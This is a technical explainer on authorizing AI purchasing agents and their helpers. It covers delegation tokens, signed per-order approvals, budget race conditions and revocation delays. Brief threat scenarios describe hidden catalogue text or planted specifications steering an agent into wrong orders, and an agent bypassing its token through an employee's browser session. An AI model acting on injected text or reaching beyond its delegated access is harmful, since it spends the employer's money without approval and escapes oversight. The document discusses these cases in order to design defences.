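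Token exchange doesn't guarantee that authority narrows at each step of a delegation chain. Jones and colleagues give an example in which a web server trades its token for one that lasts a minute and works at a single internal service, but they leave the new token's contents to the authorization server's policy. An agent that requests several scopes at several services may also get more authority than it intended, because each scope applies at every service. If a sourcing agent asks for permission to read catalogues and place orders at three suppliers, it is asking for six rights, even if it only wants to buy from one.

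Another optional field, `may_act`, identifies who may become the actor. The employee's token could name the purchasing agent there, and the server could then refuse anybody else who presents that token. The new token that the server issues isn't closely linked to the old one, so extending the old token doesn't extend the new one, and cancelling the old token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one.

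Several proposals are meant to make the chain more useful. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six sets of rules for preserving and checking a chain, which differ partly in how much of it the recipient sees. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent the actor.

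Transaction tokens are further along, with submission scheduled for December 2026 in the proposed charter from the IESG, the IETF's steering group. A company's internal services pass these short-lived signed tokens along while handling a request, so that each service can see who started it and for what purpose. They would help inside the company, but the supplier would still need a token made for it.

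### What a company's identity provider can see

Most large companies have an identity provider, a service where employees sign in once and then open their other applications without separate passwords. It can stop an employee from signing in to the supplier's portal, but not necessarily from connecting an agent to it. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) point out in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* that when one application gets access to another through OAuth, the two communicate directly and the connection isn't visible to the identity provider.

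Their proposal, also called Cross App Access, puts the identity provider in the middle:

1. The employee signs in to the application that runs the agent, and the application gets a signed statement of who she is.
2. The application sends that statement to the identity provider and asks for access to the supplier's ordering system.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it signs a grant addressed to the supplier's authorization server.
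4. The supplier's authorization server checks the grant, applies its own rules and issues an access token.

The supplier doesn't show the employee a consent screen. The grant must include her identifier, the application's client ID, a unique number and an expiry time. It can also list scopes or more detailed limits. The supplier still controls its own tokens and may give the agent less access than the grant allows, or none.

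| | Ordinary OAuth | Cross App Access |
|---|---|---|
| The employee signs in | The identity provider sees it | The identity provider sees it |
| The agent's application asks for access to the supplier | The identity provider sees nothing | The identity provider sees the request and can refuse it |
| The supplier issues an access token | The identity provider sees nothing | The identity provider knows what grant it signed, but not what the supplier issued |
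| The agent orders two bearings | The identity provider sees nothing | The identity provider sees nothing |

The single audit trail that vendors advertise covers decisions about access. To find out what the agent bought, the company still needs records from the agent or the supplier.

The grant entered MCP, the protocol for connecting models to tools, through an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. WorkOS's *Cross App Access (XAA)* traces it to the protocol's November 2025 specification, and WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) reports that it reached stable status in June 2026. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) gives the aim as replacing separate consent prompts for each server with one sign-in. The Model Context Protocol project complains that under the old method each employee decided what to connect, sometimes with a personal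 account, and the security team had no record of it.

Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic added it to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Visual Studio Code supports it too. The announcement also lists servers from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase, though Atlassian describes its version as a private beta. In *Adopting the Cross App Access Protocol*, Auth0, which Okta owns, promised more integrations from 24 August. The extension may be stable, but the grant it relies on is still an Internet-Draft.

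An administrator can approve a server once, and employees get access automatically according to their groups and roles. This is better than asking hundreds of people to judge the same request. But an agent that needs one supplier this week may get a connection to every server its user's role allows. The supplier also can't tell from the employee's role that she has allowed this agent to spend 500 euros until Friday. The company could include these terms in the grant's detailed limits, if the supplier can interpret them.

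The supplier must also already accept sign-ins from the company's identity provider. This is plausible for a regular supplier but much less so for a shop the agent has just found.

### Giving a helper 200 of the 500 euros

The purchasing agent now needs a helper to buy some filters for no more than 200 euros. The agent should be able to pass on part of its authority, and the helper shouldn't be able to expand that part back into the agent's full authority. Engineers call this narrowing of authority "attenuation".

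Macaroons, a token design from Google in 2014, let a person pass limited authority to an agent without calling a server. They use HMAC, a kind of hash that takes a secret key as well as a message. Anyone with the key can compute the result, called a tag, but nobody can work out the key from the tag.

The supplier starts with a secret key that only it knows and computes a tag for a new token:

tag₀ = HMAC(supplier's secret key, "token 8841, company.example")

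It gives the company the token's description and tag₀. On Monday, the company adds its restrictions, using each tag as the key for the next:

tag₁ = HMAC(tag₀, "spare parts only")

tag₂ = HMAC(tag₁, "total at most 500 euros")

tag₃ = HMAC(tag₂, "valid until the end of Friday")

The purchasing agent gets the description, the three restrictions and tag₃, but none of the earlier tags. To create the helper's token it adds another line:

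tag₄ = HMAC(tag₃, "total at most 200 euros")

The helper sends the supplier the description, all four restrictions and tag₄. The supplier starts from its secret key, recomputes every tag in order and checks that the last one matches tag₄. Then it applies all the restrictions. If the helper deletes the 200-euro limit, it needs tag₃ to make the token valid, but it can't recover tag₃ from tag₄. If it adds "total at most 1,000 euros", the supplier still applies the lower limits. So the helper can narrow its authority further but can't widen it.

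This protects each token, but not necessarily the budget. The purchasing agent still has its own 500-euro token, so if the supplier counts spending separately for each token, the agent and its helper can spend 700 euros between them. With three such helpers, they can spend 1,100 euros. To prevent this, the supplier has to add up all orders that derive from token 8841 and keep a separate count for each helper. Even that fails if the agent uses two suppliers, each with a separate token and 500-euro limit, because neither supplier knows what the other has sold. The company would have to split the budget between the suppliers in advance or pay through something that keeps a common total, such as a card with a 500-euro limit.

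The agent could instead ask a central authorization server for the helper's token. The server can check whether the company allows helpers at all, deduct 200 euros from the agent's remaining budget and record the decision. The supplier only needs to understand the finished token, not a chain of restrictions. But token exchange normally leaves the old token valid, as Jones and colleagues note, so the purchasing agent could still spend its original 500 euros, bringing the total to 700 euros again. To prevent this, the server would have to replace that token with one for 300 euros and make sure the supplier rejects the old one.

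A central server also has to be running and reachable whenever an agent needs a helper. A call to a nearby server may take only milliseconds, which hardly matters for a few orders a day, but an agent that starts hundreds of short-lived helpers could make the server a bottleneck. For a company that runs all its own agents, central control and records are probably worth the delay. Macaroons make more sense when agents have to delegate quickly or without a connection to the server.

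A macaroon is normally a bearer token, so a thief who copies the helper's token can spend the 200 euros unless someone has added a restriction requiring proof that the user holds a particular private key. Macaroons are also awkward to use between parties that don't share a secret key, because HMAC requires the same key to check a tag as to create it. The supplier can check macaroons it issued itself, but if the company issued them, it would have to share its secret key with every supplier or check each token for them. Designs that use public-key signatures avoid this problem.

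*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) sets out ten requirements for delegation between companies. A supplier should be able to check that every step narrowed the authority, that the person behind the request is still the same, and that the agent sending it holds the right key. It should be able to do this without calling the agent's company during the order, because such calls add delay, fail when the company's server is down, and let the company log each use. Reece concludes that no widely deployed mechanism does this across organizations. With token exchange, the supplier has to trust that the issuing server narrowed the authority, because it can't verify this from the token alone.

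When a supplier first deals with a company, it still needs evidence from outside the protocol that the keys really belong to that company. Reece expects this burden to fall with repeated business, since the supplier can recognise the same company later even after it changes its keys.

None of these limits help if the agent can reach the service another way. If the purchasing agent can also use the employee's open browser session, it can ignore its 500-euro token and buy as her. Reece therefore assumes that the delegated token is the agent's only route to the service, and leaves the builders of the agent and the service to ensure this.

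### Extend OAuth or replace it?

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed keeping OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on it, and adding credentials that describe an agent and its permissions. They argue that authorizing an agent needn't differ much from letting a calendar application read someone's appointments. Services could keep their existing login systems and get more information about the agents using them. In one of their examples, a doctor's text-only agent logs in to a patient portal that treats it as able to do everything the doctor can. The agent bases its diagnosis on the written records and misses a specialist's video. If its credential had stated that it could only process text, the portal could have requested a human review.

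Tobin South, the lead author, also edited the OpenID Foundation paper that October, whose conclusions are more qualified. South finds that OAuth works well when one organization controls the systems and the user is present while the agent works. It may be inadequate when agents cross between organizations, run unattended for a long time or serve several people with different permissions. South also sees no clear way to narrow authority as agents create more agents. But he doesn't want each vendor to invent its own identity system, because developers would have to build the same integration repeatedly and every system would have its own vulnerabilities.

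Dick Hardt, who edited the original OAuth 2.0 specification, thinks agents need something other than OAuth. OAuth expects a program to register with a service before using it, but an agent may discover the service in the middle of a task. A program also has no identity of its own in OAuth, since each service gives it a separate client ID. Hardt adds that anyone who steals an ordinary OAuth token can use it, that services don't sign what they are asking for, and that OAuth has no built-in way to supervise an agent during a long task.

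His alternative, AAuth, gives every running agent its own key and requires it to sign every request. A person server, which the company chooses, represents the company and handles consent. In one of AAuth's five modes, the bearings order would go like this:

1. The purchasing agent sends the supplier a signed request with a token from the person server that identifies the company.
2. The supplier returns a signed description of the access the agent needs.
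3. The agent takes that description to the person server, which asks the employee or applies a policy she has already approved.
4. The person server issues a token that works only with the agent's key, and the agent uses it to place the order.

Because the supplier signs its description, an attacker can't replace it undetected with a request for access to something else. The person server can also compare the request with what the agent has done so far and with its mission, a written account of its task. Hardt argues, correctly, that no fixed permission language can settle whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. A person or another AI system therefore has to judge, and either can make mistakes. Hardt acknowledges that the token for remote services is AAuth's only hard control. Approved lists of local tools merely record what the employee agreed to.

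In three of the five modes, the supplier learns which person or company the agent represents, but the tokens it reads don't identify the agent. Hardt wants people to be able to switch agents without losing their accounts, and he doesn't want shops to favour particular agent products. In the dispute over Muse, the tokens Amazon received under these modes would not have identified Meta's agent, which was the information Amazon wanted. A shop that wants to choose which agents it admits has little reason to adopt these modes.

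Existing extensions and updates weaken some of Hardt's objections to OAuth. An extension called DPoP makes a stolen token useless without the matching key, and Hardt recommends it for existing OAuth systems. He also criticises MCP for giving an agent a new client ID at every server, but that describes an older method. According to Auth0, MCP's November 2025 update lets a program use the same web address as its client ID everywhere. That address still identifies the application and not the running copy, so his complaint about individual agents stands. His case is strongest where an agent first connects to a service, or where a service several steps down the chain unexpectedly needs the employee's consent.

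OAuth is far ahead in deployment. Hardt told the OAuth group on 1 June that AAuth had three deployments, with four more on the way. His September draft lists four implementations and rates all of them "exploratory". His own company, Hellō, built one, and Christian Posta is the contact for two. *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, which Posta wrote with Pathan and Kobler, announces Cross App Access support in a gateway for agents, so at least one early AAuth developer is backing both approaches. Hardt's design also lets services keep a working OAuth system and put AAuth in front of it.

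### Thirty-two drafts in six months

Hardt was speaking at a meeting about what to do with all the proposals for agents. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher had asked Claude to find drafts on agents and delegation and counted 32 from the previous six months. He had also collected more than 70 links to related work.

Fletcher and Claude sorted the 32 drafts into delegation, agent identity, discovery, auditing and a mixed category that included AAuth. Only seven were mainly about delegation, and all 32 built on existing standards or working group drafts, so they aren't 32 rival replacements for OAuth. The count also depends on what one person and a language model considered relevant. Fletcher's difficulty is still convincing. He said he couldn't process all the drafts even with AI's help, and he wondered how many were in use and how many were AI-generated.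 One draft he had agreed to review turned out to have little substance.

Even the names of the proposals are hard to track. Several authors used the abbreviation AIP for different proposals. Prasad and colleagues published their work on delegation chains under one IETF group in April, then under the OAuth group in June with a different document name. Fletcher estimated that following the whole subject required taking part in about six working groups.

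Anyone who builds on these drafts early may have to rewrite their code. In the September revision of AAuth, Hardt removed the actor field and renamed the address where agents request tokens, so programs written for the previous version need changes. A supplier that supports only one delegation format may also be unable to read another company's tokens. It can write a converter for each format, but each converter might drop a restriction such as a 200-euro limit.

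Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, one of the OAuth group's chairs, said that existing documents would take priority and that he wanted evidence of people willing to implement new ones. Asking for that evidence may favour large companies that can assign engineers to a draft, but it should at least filter out proposals nobody intends to use. The proposed charter includes work on delegation across organizations. Fletcher worried that a broader charter wouldn't help if the same three people still did all the work.

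Pieter Kasselman distinguished short-term fixes to existing OAuth systems from infrastructure replacements that could take nearly a decade. The company that needs bearings on Wednesday can use only the short-term fixes. It can get its purchasing agent a short-lived OAuth token, preferably one that works only with the agent's key, and go through its identity provider if the supplier supports that. It will probably still have to agree with each supplier on how to enforce the 500-euro limit.

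## How can a signature cover one particular action?

The purchasing agent's token allows it to order spare parts until Friday, but doesn't show that anybody approved two bearings for 360 euros. If hidden text in a catalogue causes the agent to order 450 euros' worth of useless filters, the supplier gets the same token and has no reason to refuse. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) gives the example of email fraud, in which a criminal tricks an employee into changing a payee's bank details. The employee has a valid login and permission to change the details, so checking these doesn't reveal the fraud.

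Approving every order would remove most of the reason to use an agent, but a company may want a person's signature on an order that is unusually expensive or that it can't cancel. That signature has to cover only that order.

### An approval for two bearings

Suppose the employee has to approve the bearings order on Wednesday morning. Her approval could contain:

```
{
  "item":     "bearing-6204",
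  "quantity": 2,
  "total":    "360.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "supplier": "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "agent":    "spiffe://company.example/purchasing/agent-7",
  "issued":   "2026-10-07T09:55:00Z",
  "expires":  "2026-10-07T10:10:00Z",
  "nonce":    "(a long random number)"
}
```

The 15-minute limit, the same as in Schrock's example, gives the agent time to send the order but not to hold it until the price changes. The last field is a nonce, a number used only once. Schrock requires it to have at least 128 random bits, so two approvals will practically never have the same nonce.

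Before signing, the employee's device has to turn the approval into bytes, and there are many ways to write the same order:

```
{"quantity": 2, "total": "360.00"}
{"total":"360.00","quantity":2}
```

Most programs treat these two lines as identical, but their hashes are different. If the supplier's software rearranged the fields before checking the hash, it would reject a genuine approval. Schrock therefore uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and writes every number in one standard way. The scheme doesn't take the fields' meaning into account, so the text values "360" and "360.00" still produce different hashes. In *Provable Authority* (2026), Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, who are executives of the identity company ChainIT, also want both sides to agree on how to write amounts, dates, missing values and accented letters.

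The device then hashes these bytes and signs the hash with the employee's private key. The key has to stay under her control. If the agent's program or the company's approval service had a copy, either could sign in her name.

The device can sign some bytes and send exactly those bytes, as with JSON Web Tokens, which avoids the need to agree on a standard form. This makes the signature easier to check, but the supplier still has to compare the signed text with the order its sales system is about to carry out.

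### What the supplier checks

| Check, in order | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The signature matches a key that the company has registered for the employee | Somebody forges or edits an approval |
| The company lets her approve such purchases | A trainee approves the order |
| The sender holds the key of the agent named in the approval | A thief uses a copied approval |
| The approval names this supplier | Somebody redirects an approval meant for another shop |
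| The current time falls within the 15 minutes | The agent uses the approval after the price has changed |
| The order in the sales system matches the signed item, quantity and total | Somebody changes 360 euros to 3,600 |
| Nobody has cancelled the approval | The order goes through after the employee has changed her mind |
| The nonce is unused, and the supplier marks it as used in the same step | The supplier ships the bearings twice |

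The supplier checks the nonce last. If it marked the nonce as used before checking the signature, an attacker who had seen the number could use it up with a junk message, and the real order would fail.

The supplier also needs a single list of used numbers, because two warehouses with separate lists would each accept the approval once. Schrock acknowledges that nobody can rule this out by examining an approval offline, and that the link between the key and the employee is only as reliable as the company's directory.

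Honest agents also send duplicates. If agent-7 loses its connection after submitting the order, it may not know whether the supplier received it, so it tries again. The supplier should recognise the number and return the original result. Blackburn and colleagues likewise want a program whose payment request times out to find out what happened before submitting it again.

### Google's payment mandates

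The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the main industry attempt to sign individual purchases. Google announced it in September 2025 and released the current version, 0.2, in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance is working to turn it into a standard.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a signed authorization a mandate. A Checkout Mandate shows the supplier what the agent may buy. A Payment Mandate shows the credential provider (for example, a digital wallet) and the other payment companies what the agent may pay. An open mandate sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed one covers a particular purchase.

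People approve mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. Who signs what depends on whether the employee is there when the agent buys:

| Stage | Employee present | Employee absent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent shops | Nobody signs a mandate | The employee approves open Checkout and Payment Mandates, and the trusted surface signs them |
| The cart is ready | The supplier signs the checkout | The supplier signs the checkout |
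| Before payment | She approves closed Checkout and Payment Mandates, and the trusted surface signs them | The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key |
| Verification | The supplier checks the closed Checkout Mandate, and the credential provider checks the closed Payment Mandate | Each also checks the purchase against the open mandate |

Both closed mandates contain a hash of the checkout that the supplier signed. If somebody attaches the payment approval for the bearings to a different cart, the hashes don't match. When the employee is absent, the open mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.

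The trusted surface can sign with the employee's key, but AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key if the supplier and the payment companies trust that provider. In a dispute, the provider's signature shows that the provider vouched for her approval. This is weaker evidence than a signature from a key that only she controls, because the provider could have signed without her.

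AP2 suits the purchasing agent's task less well than it suits buying a particular pair of shoes. The item rule in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires a list of acceptable product numbers and an exact quantity for each entry. "Spare parts" specifies neither, so the company would have to list every part the agent might need or define its own rule, which AP2 allows. The existing item rule also doesn't let one open Checkout Mandate cover several orders. For payments, AP2 does have a budget rule that covers repeated purchases. The credential provider can keep the running total because payments to different suppliers go through it, but this fails if the agent can pay through two providers that don't share their totals.

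The documentation also shows why amounts need a fixed format. It defines the limits for a single payment as whole numbers of cents, but its short example gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who copies the example means about 100 dollars, while a program that follows the definition would either reject the number or read it as about one dollar. A longer example correctly writes 200 dollars as 20000. A signature would protect the number from changes but would not show which amount the user meant.

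AP2 handles privacy carefully. An open mandate can list allowed shops as hashes instead of names, and the agent reveals only the name a verifier needs. The parts supplier can confirm that it is on the list without learning which competitors are. But the current version leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't cover a purchasing agent that hands the order to a helper.

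Companies have little experience with signatures that cover one particular action. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to examine, so they built their own test systems for *Beyond the Mandate* (2026).

### Two orders at the same moment

When the user is absent, AP2's *Flow Examples* tell the shopping agent not to create overlapping mandates until it gets a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. This rule is meant to stop the agent from spending the same authorization twice. But AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so verifiers need a safeguard that works even if the agent breaks the rule.

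Suppose the agent has spent nothing yet, its limit is 500 euros for the week, and two of its helpers submit orders for 300 euros at the same moment. The verifier handles them in parallel:

| Step | What the verifier does | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total for order A: 0 + 300 is within 500, so A passes | 0 |
| 2 | Reads the total for order B: 0 + 300 is within 500, so B passes | 0 |
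| 3 | Writes the new total for A | 300 |
| 4 | Writes the new total for B, also calculated from 0 | 300 |

The agent has now spent 600 euros, and the record shows 300. Another order for 200 euros would also pass, bringing the real total to 800.

Single-use numbers don't prevent this, because each order has its own valid number. Single use stops one approval from working twice, but says nothing about how much different approvals add up to. The verifier also has to check and reserve the money in one indivisible operation, which engineers call an atomic reservation. In a database it could look like this:

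```
UPDATE budget
SET    reserved = reserved + 300
WHERE  id = 8841
AND    spent + reserved + 300 <= 500;
```

The database makes the second order wait for the first to finish. Order A reserves 300 euros, leaving 200, so order B fails the condition. If A goes through, the verifier moves the 300 euros from reserved to spent. If the supplier rejects A, the verifier releases them. A reservation also needs a time limit, or an order that crashed halfway would keep its money reserved permanently.

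Blackburn and colleagues include this reservation in their design. In their example, two payments of 4,000 dollars arrive together when only 5,000 dollars of the month's limit remain. The system issues a credential for the first payment that works once, for that exact payment, and expires within seconds or minutes. The second payment fails. They describe an architecture that ChainIT sells and report no experiments, but reserving stock or money atomically is ordinary database practice, so this part very likely works.

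In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues, all at eBay, examined what happens when agents retry payments or run several tasks at once. They built a gateway that recalculates a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action, then checks and records a nonce in one atomic step. The gateway stopped every attack in their simulation, while a version that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none.

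The jump from 0% to 100% is less impressive than it looks, because Lan and colleagues left the relevant checks out of the comparison version, so it was bound to accept a valid mandate a second time. Their separate tests of the two mechanisms are more informative, because the hash and the nonce stopped different attacks and neither was enough alone. The gateway was also fast, taking about 3.8 milliseconds per check at 10,000 transactions per second, though it was connected to a mock merchant and not a real payment system. It can delete a nonce once the mandate has expired, so its storage doesn't keep growing with every past purchase.

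The study came out in February 2026, before version 0.2 of AP2. Aviv and colleagues say that version added defences against replay, but they still list replay as a current threat and rate it as somewhat worse when several agents can submit the same authorization at once. The atomic nonce check in the eBay study would stop those copies, but stopping the two separate orders of 300 euros requires a reservation.

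### Three drafts for signed permission

AP2 covers only purchases, but Schrock's receipts and two other proposals could also cover actions such as deleting a database. Those three proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can post, and the IETF has not endorsed any of them.

Schrock's scheme comes closest to the approval for two bearings. Each approver signs a hash of the exact action together with a nonce, the intended recipient and an expiry time. The signed text also identifies which version of the company's policy applied. Whoever proposed the action can't approve it. If the policy requires two approvers, both sign the same random number for that attempt, so nobody can combine signatures from different attempts. After the action, a receipt records that the system used up the approval.

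Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, is more worried about the operator, the company that builds and runs the agent. Before the agent starts, the user signs a receipt listing permitted and forbidden actions, a time window and a hash of the operator's instructions. The system publishes this receipt in a public log that makes later changes detectable. If the operator then alters the instructions, their hash no longer matches the one in the receipt. Nelson claims that this makes any departure from the instructions provable from the public log alone. That seems too strong, because the log doesn't show which instructions the operator actually gave the agent, and someone has to obtain those before comparing the hashes.

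*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes a signed permission with fields for actions, limits and validity. The envelope can include a hash of a type of action, such as a payment in a certain currency. Kroehl leaves the amount and recipient out of the hash because otherwise every payment would count as a different action and need a separate grant. A verifier checks the amount and recipient against limits instead. The standard value limit applies to each transaction, so the two orders of 300 euros would both pass a limit of 500 euros, even if they arrived a day apart.

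| | Schrock | Nelson | Kroehl |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | One exact action | The limits of a task and the operator's instructions | Permitted actions and their limits |
| Who signs | Each required approver | The user | The principal or a registry |
| Does it show that someone approved the 360-euro order? | Yes, if the directory links the key to the right person | Not by itself, though Nelson allows extra receipts for single actions | No, only that the order was within the limits |

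A company could use Kroehl's envelope for routine orders and Schrock's approval for the exceptions. Nelson's receipt makes the most sense when someone else runs the agent and the user doesn't fully trust them.

The evidence for all three proposals comes mainly from the people who wrote them. Schrock reports that software has checked the safety rules of his design, under assumptions he lists. Such a check can expose errors in the logic but doesn't show that a real system follows the design. Nelson has published code and runs a hosted service, and Kroehl writes that his format comes from a system in production since March 2026. This is evidence that both proposals have been built, but not that they have stopped any unauthorized actions.

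### The size of quantum-resistant signatures

Most of these designs use 64-byte signatures, such as Ed25519. A signature in ML-DSA-65, the middle-strength version of the new quantum-resistant standard ML-DSA, takes 3,309 bytes. The difference hardly matters for a single approval, but it does when an order passes through several agents and each adds a signature, especially if the signatures travel in web request headers. Headers carry text, and the usual way of encoding binary data as text makes it about a third longer.

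| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|
| One signature | 64 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| Five signatures | 320 bytes | 16,545 bytes |
| Five signatures encoded as text | 430 characters | 22,060 characters |

Five ML-DSA-65 signatures exceed 16 kilobytes (16,384 bytes) even before encoding. By default, the web servers Apache and nginx accept about 8 kilobytes in a single header, and Node.js accepts 16 kilobytes for all headers together. Two encoded signatures come to 8,824 characters, so even a chain of two is too long for one header on Apache or nginx by default. If the chain must also include the signers' public keys, each key adds 1,952 bytes before encoding.

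An administrator can raise these limits, but the request may pass through somebody else's proxies. Putting the chain in the message body is easier, where nginx accepts a megabyte by default. A company could also keep the small signatures for tokens that expire within minutes and use ML-DSA for receipts it may need in a dispute years later.

### What the employee saw

The employee's signature on the order for two bearings doesn't prove that her screen displayed that order. If the agent wrote the description on the screen, it could display "two bearings, 360 euros" while she signed an order for something else. Schrock therefore requires the signing program to build the display from the exact action it is about to sign. The approval can also include a hash of the displayed text, which a supplier can check if it trusts the program that produced the text.

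Schrock notes that a matching hash doesn't show that the text appeared on the screen, that nobody had tampered with the device, or that the employee understood what she read. Blackburn and colleagues write that in their system "the person approves the instruction, not a screen". Although the employee's key signs the instruction, she can only read it on a screen.

Even an accurate screen may not stop an employee from approving the wrong purchase. Suppose a machine needs 6205 bearings, but the agent chooses 6204s because someone planted a false specification in a catalogue. The screen correctly shows two 6204 bearings for 360 euros, the employee signs, and every check at the supplier passes. Aviv and colleagues rate this kind of manipulation before signing at 7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for replay by a single agent. The scores depend partly on their own judgement of factors such as the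 agent's autonomy, but the order seems right because a verifier can detect a used nonce, while a planted specification leaves the signature and the hashes intact.

If the employee is absent on Wednesday, she has seen only the limits she approved on Monday, and the wrong bearings may be well within them. If she is present, more detail on the screen helps only if she reads it, which becomes less likely with every request. A second approver would help if that person checked the part number against the machine's manual rather than against the agent's summary.

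## How does an agent's permission end?

An agent's permission can end through expiry, when it reaches a time or quantity limit that the issuer set in advance, or through revocation, which takes an explicit act. Suppose the purchasing agent's permission contains an expiry date of Friday, after which the supplier will stop accepting it. If the employee notices on Tuesday that the agent keeps choosing the wrong bearings and revokes the permission, somebody has to tell the supplier, because nothing in the permission itself changes.

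*Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026), a design for computing across organizations, relies mainly on expiry to end permissions. A verifier can reject an expired credential by itself, but it needs outside evidence to reject one before it expires. The design doesn't yet provide for immediate revocation.

### Wait, publish or ask

The company can give the agent credentials that last only a few minutes and refuse to renew them. It can also announce that it has revoked a credential, either in a list that suppliers download or in a message to each supplier. Or the supplier can ask the issuer whether the credential is still valid every time the agent uses it, which OAuth calls introspection.

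| | Delay before the agent stops | Load | If nobody can reach the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Up to the credential's remaining life | Every agent renews every few minutes, even when nothing is wrong | Agents keep working until their credentials run out, then they all stop |
| Published revocation | Until the supplier downloads the list or gets the message | Regular downloads, or a message to each supplier for every revocation | Suppliers miss new revocations and keep accepting the agent |
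| Asking at every use | Almost none, unless the supplier reuses old answers | One query for every action | The supplier has to refuse every agent or accept them all unchecked |

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers five-minute tokens workable for quick transactions, but finds the extra delay of a live check acceptable in most cases. The delay seems acceptable for purchases, since an order for bearings can wait a fraction of a second and is the kind of action the company most wants to be able to stop. An agent that reads thousands of catalogue pages would swamp the issuer with live checks, so a short-lived token suits it better. The supplier can use both methods, with live checks only for orders.

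Revocation can also be slower than it looks. Google tells customers who delete an API key that the key no longer works. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) deleted ten keys over two days and sent three to five requests a second after each deletion until none succeeded. The keys kept working for between about 8 and 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. The deletion reached some servers before others. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

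A security company's ten trials show that deleting a key didn't disable it immediately, though they can't establish the longest possible delay. In at least half of the trials, a ten-minute token would have expired before the deleted key stopped working. Google can disable keys faster, since its service-account keys stopped working after about five seconds and its newer Gemini keys after about a minute. Google first closed Leon's report without planning a fix, then reopened it on 22 May 2026 as a top-priority bug.

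### Stopping one of 30,000 agents

Assume that 30,000 agents hold ten-minute tokens and each renews its token after five minutes. If the renewals are evenly spread, the issuer has to handle:

30,000 agents / 300 seconds = 100 renewals per second

When an outage begins, every agent has at least five minutes left on its token, so no agent loses access in an outage of up to five minutes, as long as the agents can renew as soon as it ends. After five minutes, all 30,000 agents are overdue for renewal. If they all try within ten seconds, the issuer gets 3,000 requests a second instead of 100. In a seven-minute outage, the agents that had less than seven minutes left at the start lose access, which is two fifths of them, or 12,000.

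The same margin works against the company when it wants to stop an agent. An agent that renewed just before the company cancelled its permission keeps access for ten minutes. Shorter tokens reduce this delay, but they need more renewals and leave less time to repair an outage:

| Token lifetime, renewed halfway | Renewals per second | Longest outage that stops nobody | Longest access after cancellation |
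|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 500 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 17 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |

"Short-lived" can mean any of these. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) uses it for tokens that last up to 60 minutes.

The true stopping time can be longer than the time in the last column, because the issuer sets the expiry time by its own clock and the supplier checks it against another. If the issuer's clock is 30 seconds fast and the supplier's is 30 seconds slow, the token works for an extra minute. If the errors are reversed, the token expires a minute early, and an outage of more than four minutes can then stop some agents.

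The agent may also submit an order in the last second before its token expires. If the supplier takes four minutes to process that order, the longest stopping time is:

token lifetime + clock error + time to finish accepted work = 10 + 1 + 4 = 15 minutes

This starts when the issuer learns of the cancellation, which may be some time after the employee decides to cancel. A company that promises to stop any agent within ten minutes would need five-minute tokens here.

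A fast agent can do a lot of damage before its token expires. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that an agent performing 100 actions a second can perform 6,000 in the 60 seconds that a token lasts. Parakhin, who works at Okta, proposes tokens that run out after a fixed number of actions. With a limit of 50, a revoked agent can perform at most 50 more, however fast it is. In Parakhin's simulation, the agent performed 50 actions after revocation with this limit, 500 when a revocation message took five seconds to arrive, and 6,000 when the system waited for expiry. These numbers follow directly from the formulas, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how real systems behave.

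A token that allows three orders would suit the purchasing agent. It would still need an expiry date, because a slow agent could leave its last order unused for months. The supplier's machines would also have to share a count of the orders, as they do for the budget.

### Helpers that outlive their parent

Cancelling the purchasing agent's permission should also stop its helpers. Suppose all of them use ten-minute tokens, and a server gives a helper a new token whenever the helper presents a valid one from its parent. The company cancels the agent's permission just after a renewal. The agent's token lasts until minute 10, and just before it expires, the helper gets one that lasts until minute 20. Just before minute 20, the helper's own helper can get one that lasts until minute 30.

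To prevent this, the server should never give a child credential a later expiry time than its parent's. All three tokens then end by minute 10. Macaroons, the tokens that carry a growing list of restrictions, enforce this rule automatically because a helper can't remove the original deadline. With OAuth token exchange, the server has to enforce it.

If a parent agent's credential lasts until Friday but the company revokes it on Tuesday, a helper whose expiry is capped at its parent's could still act until Friday. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a helper loses its authority unless its parent regularly proves that it is still live. This limits how long a helper can continue without its parent, but it also stops the helpers when a parent crashes. The supplier could instead check the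 credential of every parent in the chain, which takes longer when there are more parents.
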